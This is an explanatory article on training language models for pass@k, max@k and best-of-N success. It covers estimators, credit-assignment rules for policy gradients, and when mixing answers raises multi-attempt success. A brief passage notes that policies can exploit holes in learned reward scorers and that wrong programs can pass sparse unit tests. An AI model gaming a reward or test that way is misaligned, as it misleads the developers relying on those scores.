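# Training language models for best-of-n and pass@k success instead of single-sample success

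## What does it mean to train for several attempts instead of one?

Training a language model for best-of-n or pass@k success means adjusting it so that at least one of several attempts at a problem is right. Ordinary training aims to improve the average single attempt. These goals often agree, since a model that solves a problem more often in one try also solves it more often in ten. But they can also conflict, and a good deal of research since 2024 addresses what to do in those cases.

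### The model as a policy

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, call such a rule a policy. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat a language model as a policy in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. An attempt, or sample, is one response drawn from the policy.

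Temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time, so ten attempts come out nearly identical. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, which makes the attempts more varied but also makes more of them fail. The best setting depends on how many attempts count. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) studied Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. For one small version, they found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best when a single attempt counted, and 0.8 when any success among 100 was enough. Users set the temperature after training, whereas training for several attempts changes the policy itself.

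Telling good attempts from bad ones takes a verifier, which may be an exact check or a learned model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs the response against unit tests, which compare its output with known correct outputs. No program can tell whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, so for tasks like that developers train a second model, on human preferences or labels, to predict a score. The learned scorer is easier to fool. As *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains, it is only an approximation, and the policy can find its holes. (Unit tests have limits too. The problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex came with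 7.7 tests each on average, and a wrong program can occasionally pass that many.)

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses to each problem, a program gives 1 to the correct ones and 0 to the others, and an update to the model makes the correct responses more likely. This cycle repeats, often on the same problems. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this procedure with the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

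### Counting the best of several

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given prompt is correct. For that prompt, pass@1 is simply p; for a set of problems, it is the average of p. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent, meaning that each comes separately from the same policy and none sees the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

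pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 65% of the time. On a real benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

The formula holds for one prompt at a time, and putting an average of p across prompts into it gives wrong answers. For example, one model might solve each of problems A and B half the time, while another always solves A and never solves B.

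| | p on A | p on B | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| Second model | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two models have the same pass@1. With four attempts at each problem, the first almost always solves both, while the second gains nothing because it already solves A on the first attempt and never solves B.

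Real models fall between these extremes. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, had a pass@1 of 19.2% and a pass@32 of 62.7% on five benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. If p had been 0.192 for every problem, 32 attempts would have solved 99.9% of them. The model's chances must therefore have varied widely across problems, with many on which even 32 attempts usually failed.

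The same experiments contain a milder version of the two-problem example. After training with a method called AGRO, the model scored 45.1% at one attempt, against 42.6% after training with GRPO, a widely used method that compares responses to the same prompt with one another. At 32 attempts this 2.5-point lead had disappeared, with AGRO at 69.2% and GRPO at 69.4%. These figures come from one training run per method, so the 0.2-point difference means little.

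Some tasks allow partial credit, as when a program passes seven of ten tests. For these tasks, pass@k extends naturally to max@k, the expected highest reward among k attempts. Suppose one policy always writes programs that score 0.6, while another writes programs that score 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.2 otherwise. The first policy has a higher average score (0.6 against 0.44) but a lower max@4 (0.6 against 0.81). When the only rewards are 0 and 1, max@k and pass@k are equal.

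Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A user usually still needs a way to find that answer. Best-of-N draws N samples and returns the one that a verifier ranks highest. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the verifier's score, which determines the selection, from the true reward, which determines whether the selected answer is good. If the two are identical, the success rate of best-of-N equals pass@N. If they differ, pass@N is an upper bound, because the verifier can only choose among the answers the model produced.

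Performance can fall far below that ceiling. Chen and colleagues tested an improved version of Codex that solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. When they drew 100 samples per problem and used the unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which needs no tests, solved 44.5%, so this method missed most of the improvement available from the extra samples.

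### Estimating pass@k from a batch of samples

Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k has to come from samples. The obvious way is to draw k attempts per problem and see whether any succeeds, but on a modest number of problems the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues, who took the metric from earlier work on translating pseudocode into programs, introduced the estimator that became standard. Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

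1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain only failures.

Suppose we want to estimate pass@2 from four samples, one of which is correct. The four samples form six pairs, and three of those pairs leave out the correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Using c/n as an estimate of p in the earlier formula gives a pass@k estimate that is too low when averaged over many batches, for any k above 1, unless p is exactly 0 or 1. Here it gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.44, which is lower. The bias arises because this is equivalent to drawing the pair with replacement, so one failed sample can fill both places.

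*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof that the counting formula has no such bias. Any k of the n independent samples are themselves k independent attempts, so each group of k contains a success with probability pass@k, and the share of groups that contain one is right on average. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, so a developer who wants an unbiased figure for pass@100 needs at least 100 samples per problem. Chen and colleagues drew 200. The estimator remains in everyday use, and the 2026 figures for the Qwen model above come from it, with 32 samples per problem.

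### Where training and use part ways

Reinforcement learning for language models already draws several samples for each prompt, but it still trains for a single attempt. Walder and Karkhanis point out that common algorithms reward each sample independently, which improves pass@1. Tang and colleagues note that in ordinary training, a larger batch makes the estimate of the update less noisy but does not change its expected direction. In the two-problem example, such an objective gives both models the same score, an average reward of 0.5.

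Many uses of language models count the best of several attempts. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) motivate *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* by noting that researchers often evaluate reasoning models by repeated sampling and treat a problem as solved if any sample is correct. In the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, an entry submits exactly two outputs for each test grid and scores if either matches the solution, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, currently has a setting for one to four attempts at a task, which OpenAI's *Command line options* labels "best-of-N". The user can then act as the verifier by reviewing the results and keeping one.

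The ARC rule also lets a contestant look at the first output and deliberately make the second one different. The pass@k formula and most of the training methods instead assume that attempts are independent, each made without access to the others. Any variety among the attempts must then come from the randomness of one shared policy.

Some uses require every attempt to succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares pass@k with a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of passing at least one of three trials, but only a 42% chance of passing all three. A customer-service agent that has to be right every time should be measured by pass^k, and training it for pass@k would be a mistake.

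Training for single-sample success can make sense even when a model will get several attempts. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model avoids specializing too early if its training ignores how it will be sampled, and a developer may not know whether users will draw one sample or fifty. But they worry that such a model may benefit less from extra attempts than it would have if it had been trained for them.

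### Three families of method

One family of methods puts pass@k or max@k into the reward. The samples for a prompt are scored together, so the credit for a correct answer depends on whether the other samples were also correct. Walder and Karkhanis, Tang and colleagues, and Takashiro and colleagues work on methods of this kind, which differ mainly in how they turn the joint score into credit for each sample.

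Chow and colleagues' inference-aware fine-tuning builds the selection procedure into the training objective. The model generates N candidates, a verifier picks one, and training updates the policy according to the picked answer's actual quality. The objective therefore allows for verifier mistakes. With an exact verifier it reduces to pass@N, so there is no sharp line between this family of methods and those that reward pass@k.

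In the remaining family of methods, the developer draws many responses, keeps the correct or best ones, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. A related method, best-of-N distillation, trains the policy so that one sample is distributed like the output of best-of-N. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) state that they want the quality of best-of-N from a single response, because best-of-N takes roughly N times as much compute.

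Distillation has a different goal from pass@k rewards and inference-aware fine-tuning, although the phrase "best of N" appears in both literatures. Those methods prepare a model for a user who will draw many samples, whereas distillation draws many samples during training so that the user needs only one. With an exact verifier and N = 4, perfect distillation would raise the single-attempt success rate of the first model in the table from 0.5 to 0.94 on both problems. It would not help the second model on problem B, because there is no correct sample to select.

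The two goals need not conflict. Sessa and colleagues observe that taking the best of N from a policy that already reproduces best-of-N is the same as taking the best of N² from the original, so a perfectly distilled model would also do better when sampled repeatedly. But the same improvement can matter much more for one goal than for the other. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts single-attempt failures to a tenth, which is the purpose of distillation, but adds only about 0.0001 to pass@4. On a problem that the model almost never solves, pass@k is roughly k times p, so raising p from 0.001 to 0.002 barely changes single-attempt success but lifts pass@32 from about 3% to about 6%.

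## How does a pass@k reward change the credit each sample gets?

Training changes a model in small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the objective, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) raises the objective fastest. For pass@k on a single prompt, one line of calculus gives that gradient. Pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so by the chain rule

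gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p

Ordinary pass@1 training already follows the gradient of p, the probability that a single sample is correct. So on any one prompt, the pass@k gradient points in the same direction and differs only in size.

### A weight on prompts

The size of the weight matters because the same model is trained on many prompts. For k = 8, a prompt the model solves 10% of the time gets a weight of 3.83, one it solves half the time gets 0.06, and one it solves 90% of the time gets less than a millionth. The weight drops below 1, its value in ordinary training, once the model solves the prompt more than about 26% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this weighting and connects it to focal loss, a supervised learning technique that shrinks the contribution of examples a model already gets right.

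These weights can change whether an update counts as an improvement. Suppose an update would raise p from 0.50 to 0.52 on one prompt and lower it from 0.100 to 0.099 on another. Average single-attempt success would rise by almost a percentage point, but pass@8 would gain only 0.001 on the first prompt and lose 0.004 on the second, so an algorithm that trains for pass@8 should reject the update.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) explains the formula as follows. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only case where one more success changes the outcome. The formula multiplies this by k because any of the k attempts could be the one that changes the outcome.

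A policy-gradient method estimates the gradient from samples. For each sampled response, it finds the direction that would make that response more likely and multiplies it by a credit. It then adds up the results. A credit rule is unbiased if these sums, averaged over many batches, equal the true gradient. Many rules are unbiased for pass@k, but some waste samples because their updates are much noisier than others.

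### Credit for the only success

The simplest unbiased rule gives every sample in a group of k the group's best reward. If one of eight attempts is correct, all eight get a credit of 1, and the update makes the seven wrong responses more likely along with the right one. These errors average out over many batches, but any single update is noisy. Tang and colleagues note that the variance of this rule grows in proportion to k.

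The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each sample's credit. The baseline can be any quantity that does not depend on that sample, and subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. This works because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so the updates from a constant credit cancel on average. The credit that remains after the subtraction is called the advantage.

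As their baseline, Tang and colleagues use the best reward that the group would have had without the sample. The advantage is therefore

best reward in the group − best reward in the group without this sample

With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct sample gets a credit of 1 if it is the only correct one in its group. If two samples are correct, both get 0, because removing either would still leave a correct sample in the group. Wrong samples always get 0. With graded rewards, only the top sample gets credit, equal to its reward minus the second-highest reward.

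This rule closely matches the gradient formula, since it directly tests whether the other k − 1 attempts failed. But most groups produce no update, because a group of k contains exactly one success with probability kp(1 − p)^(k−1), which is highest at p = 1/k. For k = 8, this probability is 39% when p is 1/8, about 7% when p is 0.01 and 3% when p is 0.5.

Comparisons with ordinary training are also hard to interpret. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule shifts effort toward hard prompts, removes all learning from wrong samples, and shrinks the overall update. Any of these three changes could explain why a model trained this way does better or worse than one trained with GRPO.

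Tang and colleagues also try a variant that subtracts the group's average advantage from every sample's advantage. In a group of four with one success, the correct sample then gets 3/4 and each wrong one gets −1/4, so the wrong samples also contribute to the update. This introduces bias, because the average includes the sample's own advantage. They show that the variant instead optimizes the best reward among the k − 1 samples that remain when one is dropped, averaged over which one is dropped. For independent attempts, this is max@(k−1). A developer who uses the variant with groups of four is therefore training for pass@3, which may be acceptable in exchange for less noise. With groups of two, the developer is training for pass@1.

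### Averaging over every group of k

In Tang and colleagues' rule, k equals the number of samples, so a developer who draws 16 samples per prompt has to train for pass@16 or split the samples into separate groups. Walder and Karkhanis remove this restriction with an estimator that works for any k up to the number of samples.

The estimator considers every possible group of k among the n samples. Each member of a group gets a credit of 1 if the group contains a success and 0 if it does not. The estimator then averages each sample's credit over all the groups, counting 0 for groups that exclude the sample. A correct sample belongs to a fraction k/n of the groups, all of which contain a success, so its credit is k/n. A wrong sample belongs to the same fraction of groups but gets credit only in groups where another member is correct. Its credit is k/n times the fraction of groups of k − 1, drawn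 from the other n − 1 samples, that contain a success.

In the earlier example, k = 2 and one of the four samples is correct. The correct sample is in three of the six possible pairs, and all three succeed, so its credit is 3/6 = 1/2. Each wrong sample is also in three pairs, but only the pair with the correct sample succeeds, so its credit is 1/6.

Like the counting formula for pass@k, the estimator is unbiased because each group is a fair draw of k attempts, so the blunt rule is right on average for every group. Averaging over all six pairs lowers the variance because it removes the randomness of an arbitrary choice of one pair, leaving only the randomness of sampling.

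The benefit shrinks as k approaches n, and at k = n only one group is left. Walder and Karkhanis attribute the rising variance to the falling number of groups, but this cannot fully explain it, because the number of groups can also rise with k. Sixteen samples form 1,820 groups of four and 12,870 groups of eight. The groups of eight provide less independent information because they overlap much more. Sixteen samples can be split into four separate groups of four, but only two separate groups of eight.

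Walder and Karkhanis describe a wrong sample's credit as encouragement to explore, but it mostly results from how the reward is shared within a group. The 1/6 comes entirely from another sample's success, so it does not depend on what the wrong sample contains. A correct sample's credit includes a similar share that it would have received even if it had been wrong. By the argument about baselines, subtracting these shares does not change the average update. Walder and Karkhanis subtract them in the version they use for their experiments, which applies Tang and colleagues' subtraction inside every group and then averages the results. In the example, the correct sample keeps its 1/2 and each wrong sample drops to 0.

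An experiment in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025; not the Chen of the Codex paper) supports this reading. To test whether pass@k training helps because it sometimes rewards wrong answers, they flipped the reward of 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses in ordinary training. Performance got worse as the share of flipped rewards increased.

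For graded rewards, the same averaging gives max@k. A sample's credit is the sum of the highest reward in each group that contains it, divided by the total number of groups. Suppose four programs pass 2, 4, 6 and 10 of ten tests, the reward is the fraction passed, and k = 2. The best program is in three pairs with a maximum of 1.0 each, so it gets 3.0/6 = 0.5. The worst is in pairs with maxima of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, so it gets 2.0/6 = 0.33. After subtracting the other program's reward in each pair, the four credits are 0, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.30. The best program gets most of the credit, but the middle two get some because each is the better program in at least one pair.

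Computing the credit doesn't require listing the groups. Once the rewards are sorted in ascending order, the sample in position i is the best member of C(i − 1, k − 1) groups, and similar formulas give the number of groups in which a higher-ranked sample is best. This takes about as much computation as sorting n numbers, which is negligible compared with generating the responses.

### Adjusting GRPO directly

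Chen and colleagues reached a similar rule from a different starting point. GRPO takes each sample's reward, subtracts the average reward of all the samples for that prompt, and divides by their standard deviation. Chen and colleagues apply the same calculation to groups of samples instead of single samples.

Their first version splits the samples into separate groups of k, scores each group by its best reward, normalizes these scores across groups, and gives every sample its group's advantage. This needs many samples. Their next version forms groups by drawing repeatedly from one pool, so a response can appear in several groups and collect credit from each. With 32 responses per prompt, it came close to the pass@k results that separate groups reached with 128. Random grouping adds noise, so in the final version they replace it with exact formulas that cover all possible groups.

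If G is the share of groups of k samples that contain a success, and s is the standard deviation √(G(1 − G)), then a correct sample gets an advantage of (1 − G)/s. A wrong sample gets (H − G)/s, where H is the share of successful groups among those that contain it. Groups that contain a given wrong sample succeed less often than groups overall, so H is below G and the wrong sample's advantage is negative. With four samples, one success and k = 2, G and s are both 1/2, so the correct sample gets 1 and each wrong sample gets −1/3.

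Chen and colleagues add up the absolute advantages of all samples for a prompt to measure how much that prompt influences training. Under GRPO, the total peaks when half the samples are correct and falls off equally on both sides. Under their pass@k rule, it peaks at a lower accuracy and falls to zero on easy prompts. They report the peak at 25% accuracy for 32 samples, which matches their formulas for k = 4. For k = 8, the formulas give a peak at 4 correct samples out of 32, or 12.5%.

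Dividing by the standard deviation makes the rule a biased estimator of the pass@k gradient, so it is natural to ask what it does optimize. Thrampoulidis and colleagues answer this by working backward. If the objective is some function F(p) of the success rate, its gradient is the slope of F times the gradient of p. One can therefore read the weight that an algorithm gives each prompt as the slope of an unknown F, and integrate to find it. For GRPO, the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin(√p). For Chen and colleagues' rule, the answer is

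F = (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k)

This holds when n is much larger than k. With few samples, the correspondence is only approximate.

The transformed reward rises whenever pass@k rises, and both are highest at p = 1, so the transformation would not matter if a model could solve every prompt with certainty. It matters when improving on some prompts makes the model worse on others. The true pass@8 gradient weights a prompt with p = 0.1 about 4.8 million times as heavily as one with p = 0.9. The ratio is about 970 for the transformed reward and 1 for GRPO. The transformed reward therefore preserves much more of the signal from easy prompts than the true gradient does, but it still strongly favors hard prompts.

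A developer can also start by choosing any increasing function F of the success rate p, then multiply ordinary advantages by its slope. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that a broad class of methods with binary rewards can be described this way, including some that their inventors justified only by intuition. For example, some developers multiply GRPO's update by the share of wrong samples to focus on hard prompts. This amounts to maximizing arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)), where the last term is the standard deviation of the reward and favors prompts on which the model still sometimes fails.

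### Centering the credit

In Walder and Karkhanis's experimental version, a correct sample gets a positive or zero advantage, and a wrong one always gets zero. Takashiro and colleagues identify the lack of negative advantages as a defect. The rule is unbiased, but its average advantage is above zero, so each update includes a general push toward whatever the policy sampled. This push cancels over many batches but adds noise in the meantime.

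Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline that leaves out two samples. For sample i, the baseline is the average of the advantages the other samples would have received in a batch without i. Removing i keeps the baseline independent of i, as a baseline must be. The average of the other samples' actual advantages would depend on i, because another sample's success counts for less when sample i is correct. The corrected advantages add up to zero in every batch. The method requires k to be at most n − 1, since otherwise too few samples remain after i is removed.

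A sample's credit equals, up to a constant factor, the average best reward of the groups of k samples that contain it, minus the average best reward of the groups that do not. This difference is a natural measure of what the sample contributes.

The table gives the credit of a correct sample and of a wrong one, in that order, for four samples and k = 2.

| Credit rule | 1 of 4 correct | 2 of 4 correct | 3 of 4 correct |
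|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass@1 training, minus the average of the other rewards | 1/4, −1/12 | 1/6, −1/6 | 1/12, −1/4 |
| Walder and Karkhanis, before subtraction | 1/2, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Walder and Karkhanis, after subtraction inside each pair | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/6, 0 |
| Takashiro and colleagues | 1/2, −1/6 | 1/6, −1/6 | 0, 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1, −1/3 | 0.45, −0.45 | 0, 0 |

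Takashiro and colleagues' credits are the ordinary ones multiplied by 2, 1 and 0 as the number of correct samples rises. These multipliers are batch estimates of the prompt weight from the start of the section, which is 2(1 − p) for k = 2. Within each column, Chen and colleagues' credits are proportional to Takashiro and colleagues', because dividing by the standard deviation changes only the scale. That scale varies from prompt to prompt, so the two rules give the same direction for each prompt but weight the prompts differently.

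In simulations with a known gradient, Takashiro and colleagues found that their estimator's error kept shrinking as they averaged over more batches, up to a million, while the error of the version that leaves out only one sample stayed constant. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with k = 2, a proxy for the variance of the updates was 77.4% lower than with Walder and Karkhanis's rule. The improvement may be smaller in other settings. In the simulations, with eight samples, it was largest at moderate k and shrank as k grew, because few samples then remained for computing the baseline.

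### Reusing samples from an older policy

All of these derivations assume that the samples come from the current policy. But generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. Ordinary training corrects for this by multiplying each sample's credit by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one.

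For max@k, the correction has to apply to groups. A group's ratio is the product of its members' ratios, which differs from group to group, so the simple counting formulas no longer work. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) derives the corrected gradient, then approximates it by writing each ratio as 1 plus a small deviation and replacing the product with 1 plus the sum of the deviations. This approximation can again be computed by sorting and counting.

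The approximation is accurate only while the policy stays close to the old one. If eight samples each have a ratio of 1.02, the true product is 1.17 and the approximation gives 1.16. If each has a ratio of 1.2, where clipping starts in Bagirov and colleagues' training setup, the true product is 4.3 and the approximation gives 2.6. The error should be smaller for a typical group, because deviations in opposite directions partly cancel, but combining large k with many updates per batch is risky.

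### Does the signal vanish where it matters?

*Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, 2025) concludes from the same gradient formula that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. When p is near 0, the formula weights the gradient of p by nearly k, but the algorithm has to estimate that gradient from samples. If none of them is correct, the estimate is zero, and multiplying it by k has no effect. When p is near 1, this weight approaches zero, so the model gets almost no signal to improve further, and drawing k samples for the prompt wastes computation.

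Yu adds an argument about solutions the policy has not yet found. Suppose a problem has two families of correct answers, and the policy produces the second with probability below ε. The probability that k samples include an answer from the second family is then at most about kε, which is less than 1% for ε = 0.001 and k = 8. The update reinforces the family that appears in the samples, the other stays rare, and pass@k converges to pass@1 as the policy concentrates.

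The point about p near 0 also holds for pass@1. A batch without a success produces no update under GRPO or any other rule in the table, so problems with p at or extremely close to 0 are out of reach for both objectives. This is a reason to want something better than either, such as an explicit search for new solutions, rather than a reason to prefer pass@1. When a rare success does occur, a pass@k rule gives it more credit. With 16 samples, one success and k = 8, Walder and Karkhanis's rule gives the correct sample a credit of 1/2, compared with 1/16 in ordinary training. This seems to matter in practice. On easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, they found that a Gemma model trained for pass@1 solved only 12% of its training problems at least once, while one trained for pass@8 solved 84%. They think better exploration is the likely cause, though they did not isolate it.

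Graded rewards can help with some of those problems. If no program passes all ten tests but one passes seven, max@k can still reinforce that program. Bagirov and colleagues argue for graded rewards for this reason, after finding that GRPO with all-or-nothing rewards made a code model worse than it had been before training. Graded rewards require partial scores that track progress, which tests often provide for programs but a final numerical answer in mathematics usually does not.

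Whether the vanishing weight near p = 1 is a flaw depends on what the developer wants. At p = 0.9, eight attempts already succeed with probability 0.99999999, so a pass@8 objective should give the prompt little further weight. Chen and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training gets stuck at a mediocre level because it trains too much on easy prompts. In their experiments, setting the credit on easy prompts to zero delayed the plateau but didn't prevent it, and letting the credit fade gradually worked better.

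A developer who also cares about single attempts can restore the signal. Walder and Karkhanis train with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switch to k = 1, and Chen and colleagues also follow pass@k training with pass@1 training. Chen and colleagues also mix the two advantages, weighting pass@k by the share of correct samples and pass@1 by the share of wrong samples. At p = 0.9, the mixture keeps about a tenth of GRPO's signal, far more than their pure pass@8 rule does. Yu's complaint about waste still applies, because none of these methods recovers the computation spent on sampling prompts the model has already mastered, but ordinary training also wastes much of its sampling on such prompts.

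Decugis and colleagues find that hard prompts give more informative updates, but also noisier ones because a batch contains few successes to learn from. Yu does not discuss this drawback of weighting hard prompts more heavily. Decugis and colleagues recommend focusing on hard prompts while the model is still exploring and on medium ones later, which is another argument against keeping k fixed throughout training.

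The pass@k gradient is parallel to the pass@1 gradient for one prompt, but generally not for a collection of prompts, as the example with two competing prompts showed. Yu's claim that pass@k offers no distinct signal is therefore true only in the single-prompt case. The single-prompt result also rules out a popular explanation of why pass@k training should work, which is that it directly rewards diverse solutions. With an exact verifier, a sample's credit depends only on whether it is correct and how many samples were correct. Two correct solutions get the same credit whether they take entirely different routes or are identical.

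## When does spreading probability over different answers pay?

Pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct responses, so the best policy for a prompt with a known correct answer puts all its probability on correct responses. This policy is as certain to succeed with one attempt as with eight.

Nishimori and Parmas (2026) prove in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* that this also holds for graded rewards. The best of several attempts cannot exceed the best reward available, so a policy that always produces the best response is optimal for any number of attempts.

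Even with a known reward, training for several attempts can temporarily make a policy more random. In the paper's main illustration, the policy draws a number from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are both trained. The reward is highest at zero and falls with the square of the distance from it. When only one attempt counts, every update narrows the spread. When several attempts count and the mean is far from zero, updates widen the spread, because the best draw usually lies on the side of the mean nearer zero, and a wider distribution puts that draw closer still. Once the mean approaches zero, the spread shrinks again and eventually vanishes. An entropy bonus, a common way to reward randomness directly, leaves a permanent spread in the same example.

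*RSPO* (2025), which presents a training method for pass@k and max@k, argues that once a model is likely to succeed within k attempts, making each attempt more likely to succeed achieves little, so the remaining probability could go to responses that might earn a higher reward. But on a single prompt with an exact verifier, no response earns a higher reward than a correct answer, so moving probability away from correct answers can only lower pass@k. The argument applies only when other responses might be right if the favored one is wrong.

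### Two answers and no way to tell which is right

Spreading probability over different answers can help when a policy cannot distinguish between situations that need different answers. Suppose users ask for a program that reads dates such as 03/04/2025. The unit tests require the month first for 60% of users and the day first for the other 40%, but the prompt doesn't indicate which. Answer A puts the month first and answer B puts the day first. The policy chooses A with probability x, and all k attempts for a user are run against the same tests.

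If the month comes first, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − x)^k. If the day comes first, they all fail with probability x^k. Therefore

pass@k = 0.6 × (1 − (1 − x)^k) + 0.4 × (1 − x^k)

For k = 1 this is 0.4 + 0.2x, which is highest at x = 1, so the model should always choose A and succeed 60% of the time. But a model that always chooses A gains nothing from further attempts, because they all fail together. For k of 2 or more, setting the derivative to zero gives the best mix:

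x / (1 − x) = 1.5^(1/(k−1))

where 1.5 is the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. For k = 2, the best x is 0.6. This raises pass@2 from 0.60 to 0.76, while pass@1 falls from 0.60 to 0.52. For k = 4, the best x is 0.53 and pass@4 is 0.94. As k grows, x approaches one half, since with many attempts the main danger is that none of them tries the right answer.

The exact mix matters much less than giving both answers substantial probability. With four attempts, any x between 0.4 and 0.7 gives a pass@4 of about 0.90 or more, but x = 0.95 gives only 0.67.

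Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) analyze the same problem with odds of 75% to 25% in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*. They find that the best policy always picks the likelier option if it gets one attempt and mixes the two options if it gets more. When they remove the uncertainty, the best policy puts all its probability on the correct option, however many attempts it gets. So spreading probability helps only if the policy gets several attempts and is uncertain about the answer.

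The month-first and day-first users are in effect two prompts that look identical to the model. Mixing makes the two success rates more equal, which raises pass@k, as in the earlier two-problem example. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, call interference between two prompts negative when a small update that improves one tends to worsen the other. The date example is an extreme case because every increase in one success rate lowers the other by the same amount.

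The same reasoning applies to mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer. Suppose a model can't distinguish between two kinds of inequality problem, and that induction solves 60% of the problems and a convexity argument solves the rest. The 60-40 split then reflects the model's inability to tell which method a problem needs. If it learned to do so, it could solve every problem on the first attempt. Spreading probability over the two methods is therefore an inferior substitute for telling the problems apart.

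Pass@k training can find a good mix of answers without estimating how often each is correct. Suppose the policy chooses A 90% of the time. When the tests require the month first, a correct A usually appears alongside other correct As, so it gets little credit. When they require the day first, a correct B is often the only success in its group, so it gets full credit. These rare but large credits raise the probability of B until the updates toward A and B balance.

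The mix that is best for pass@k can still be a poor choice. If A is right 99% of the time and k = 8, the formula (with 99 in place of 1.5) gives x = 0.66. This raises pass@8 from 0.99 to 0.9995 but lowers single-attempt success from 99% to 66%. A developer would accept that only if users draw eight samples and a reliable verifier picks the right one.

### How much probability each answer should get

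With more than two possible answers, the best policy equalizes the product of two probabilities across all the answers it uses. These are the chance that the answer is right and the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all missed it. If the products differed, moving some probability to the answer with the larger product would raise pass@k. In the date example with k = 2 and x = 0.6, the products are equal, at 0.6 × 0.4 for A and 0.4 × 0.6 for B. At x = 0.9 they would be 0.06 and 0.36, so the policy should choose B more often.

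If the policy never gives an answer, the other attempts always miss it, so its product equals its chance of being right. If that chance is below the common value, the answer should stay unused. For example, suppose three answers are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With two attempts, the best policy gives the first answer with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which makes both products 0.2, and never gives the third. The best policy first uses the third answer at k = 4, with probability 0.11.

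A similar principle holds even when the attempts are not independent. *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning* (2026) considers a set of responses whose successes may depend on one another in any way. Adding a response raises the chance of at least one success by the probability that the new response is right and all the others are wrong, and this gain never increases as the set grows. A response that is usually right can therefore add almost nothing if the others are right in the same cases, so a weaker response that is right in different cases can add more.

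*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training on the logarithm of p instead of pass@k. The paper shows that the gradient of log p is the sum of the pass@k gradients for every k from 1 upward, each divided by k, so this objective doesn't require choosing a particular number of attempts. In the date example, the average of log p is 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.6. With any number of possible answers, the best probabilities equal each answer's chance of being right. Log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so the best strategy gives some probability to every answer that could be right.

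With n samples per prompt, a developer can estimate only the first n terms of that sum. The best x is 0.8 with two terms and very close to 0.6 with eight. Drawing more samples in training therefore changes which policy is best and also makes the updates less noisy.

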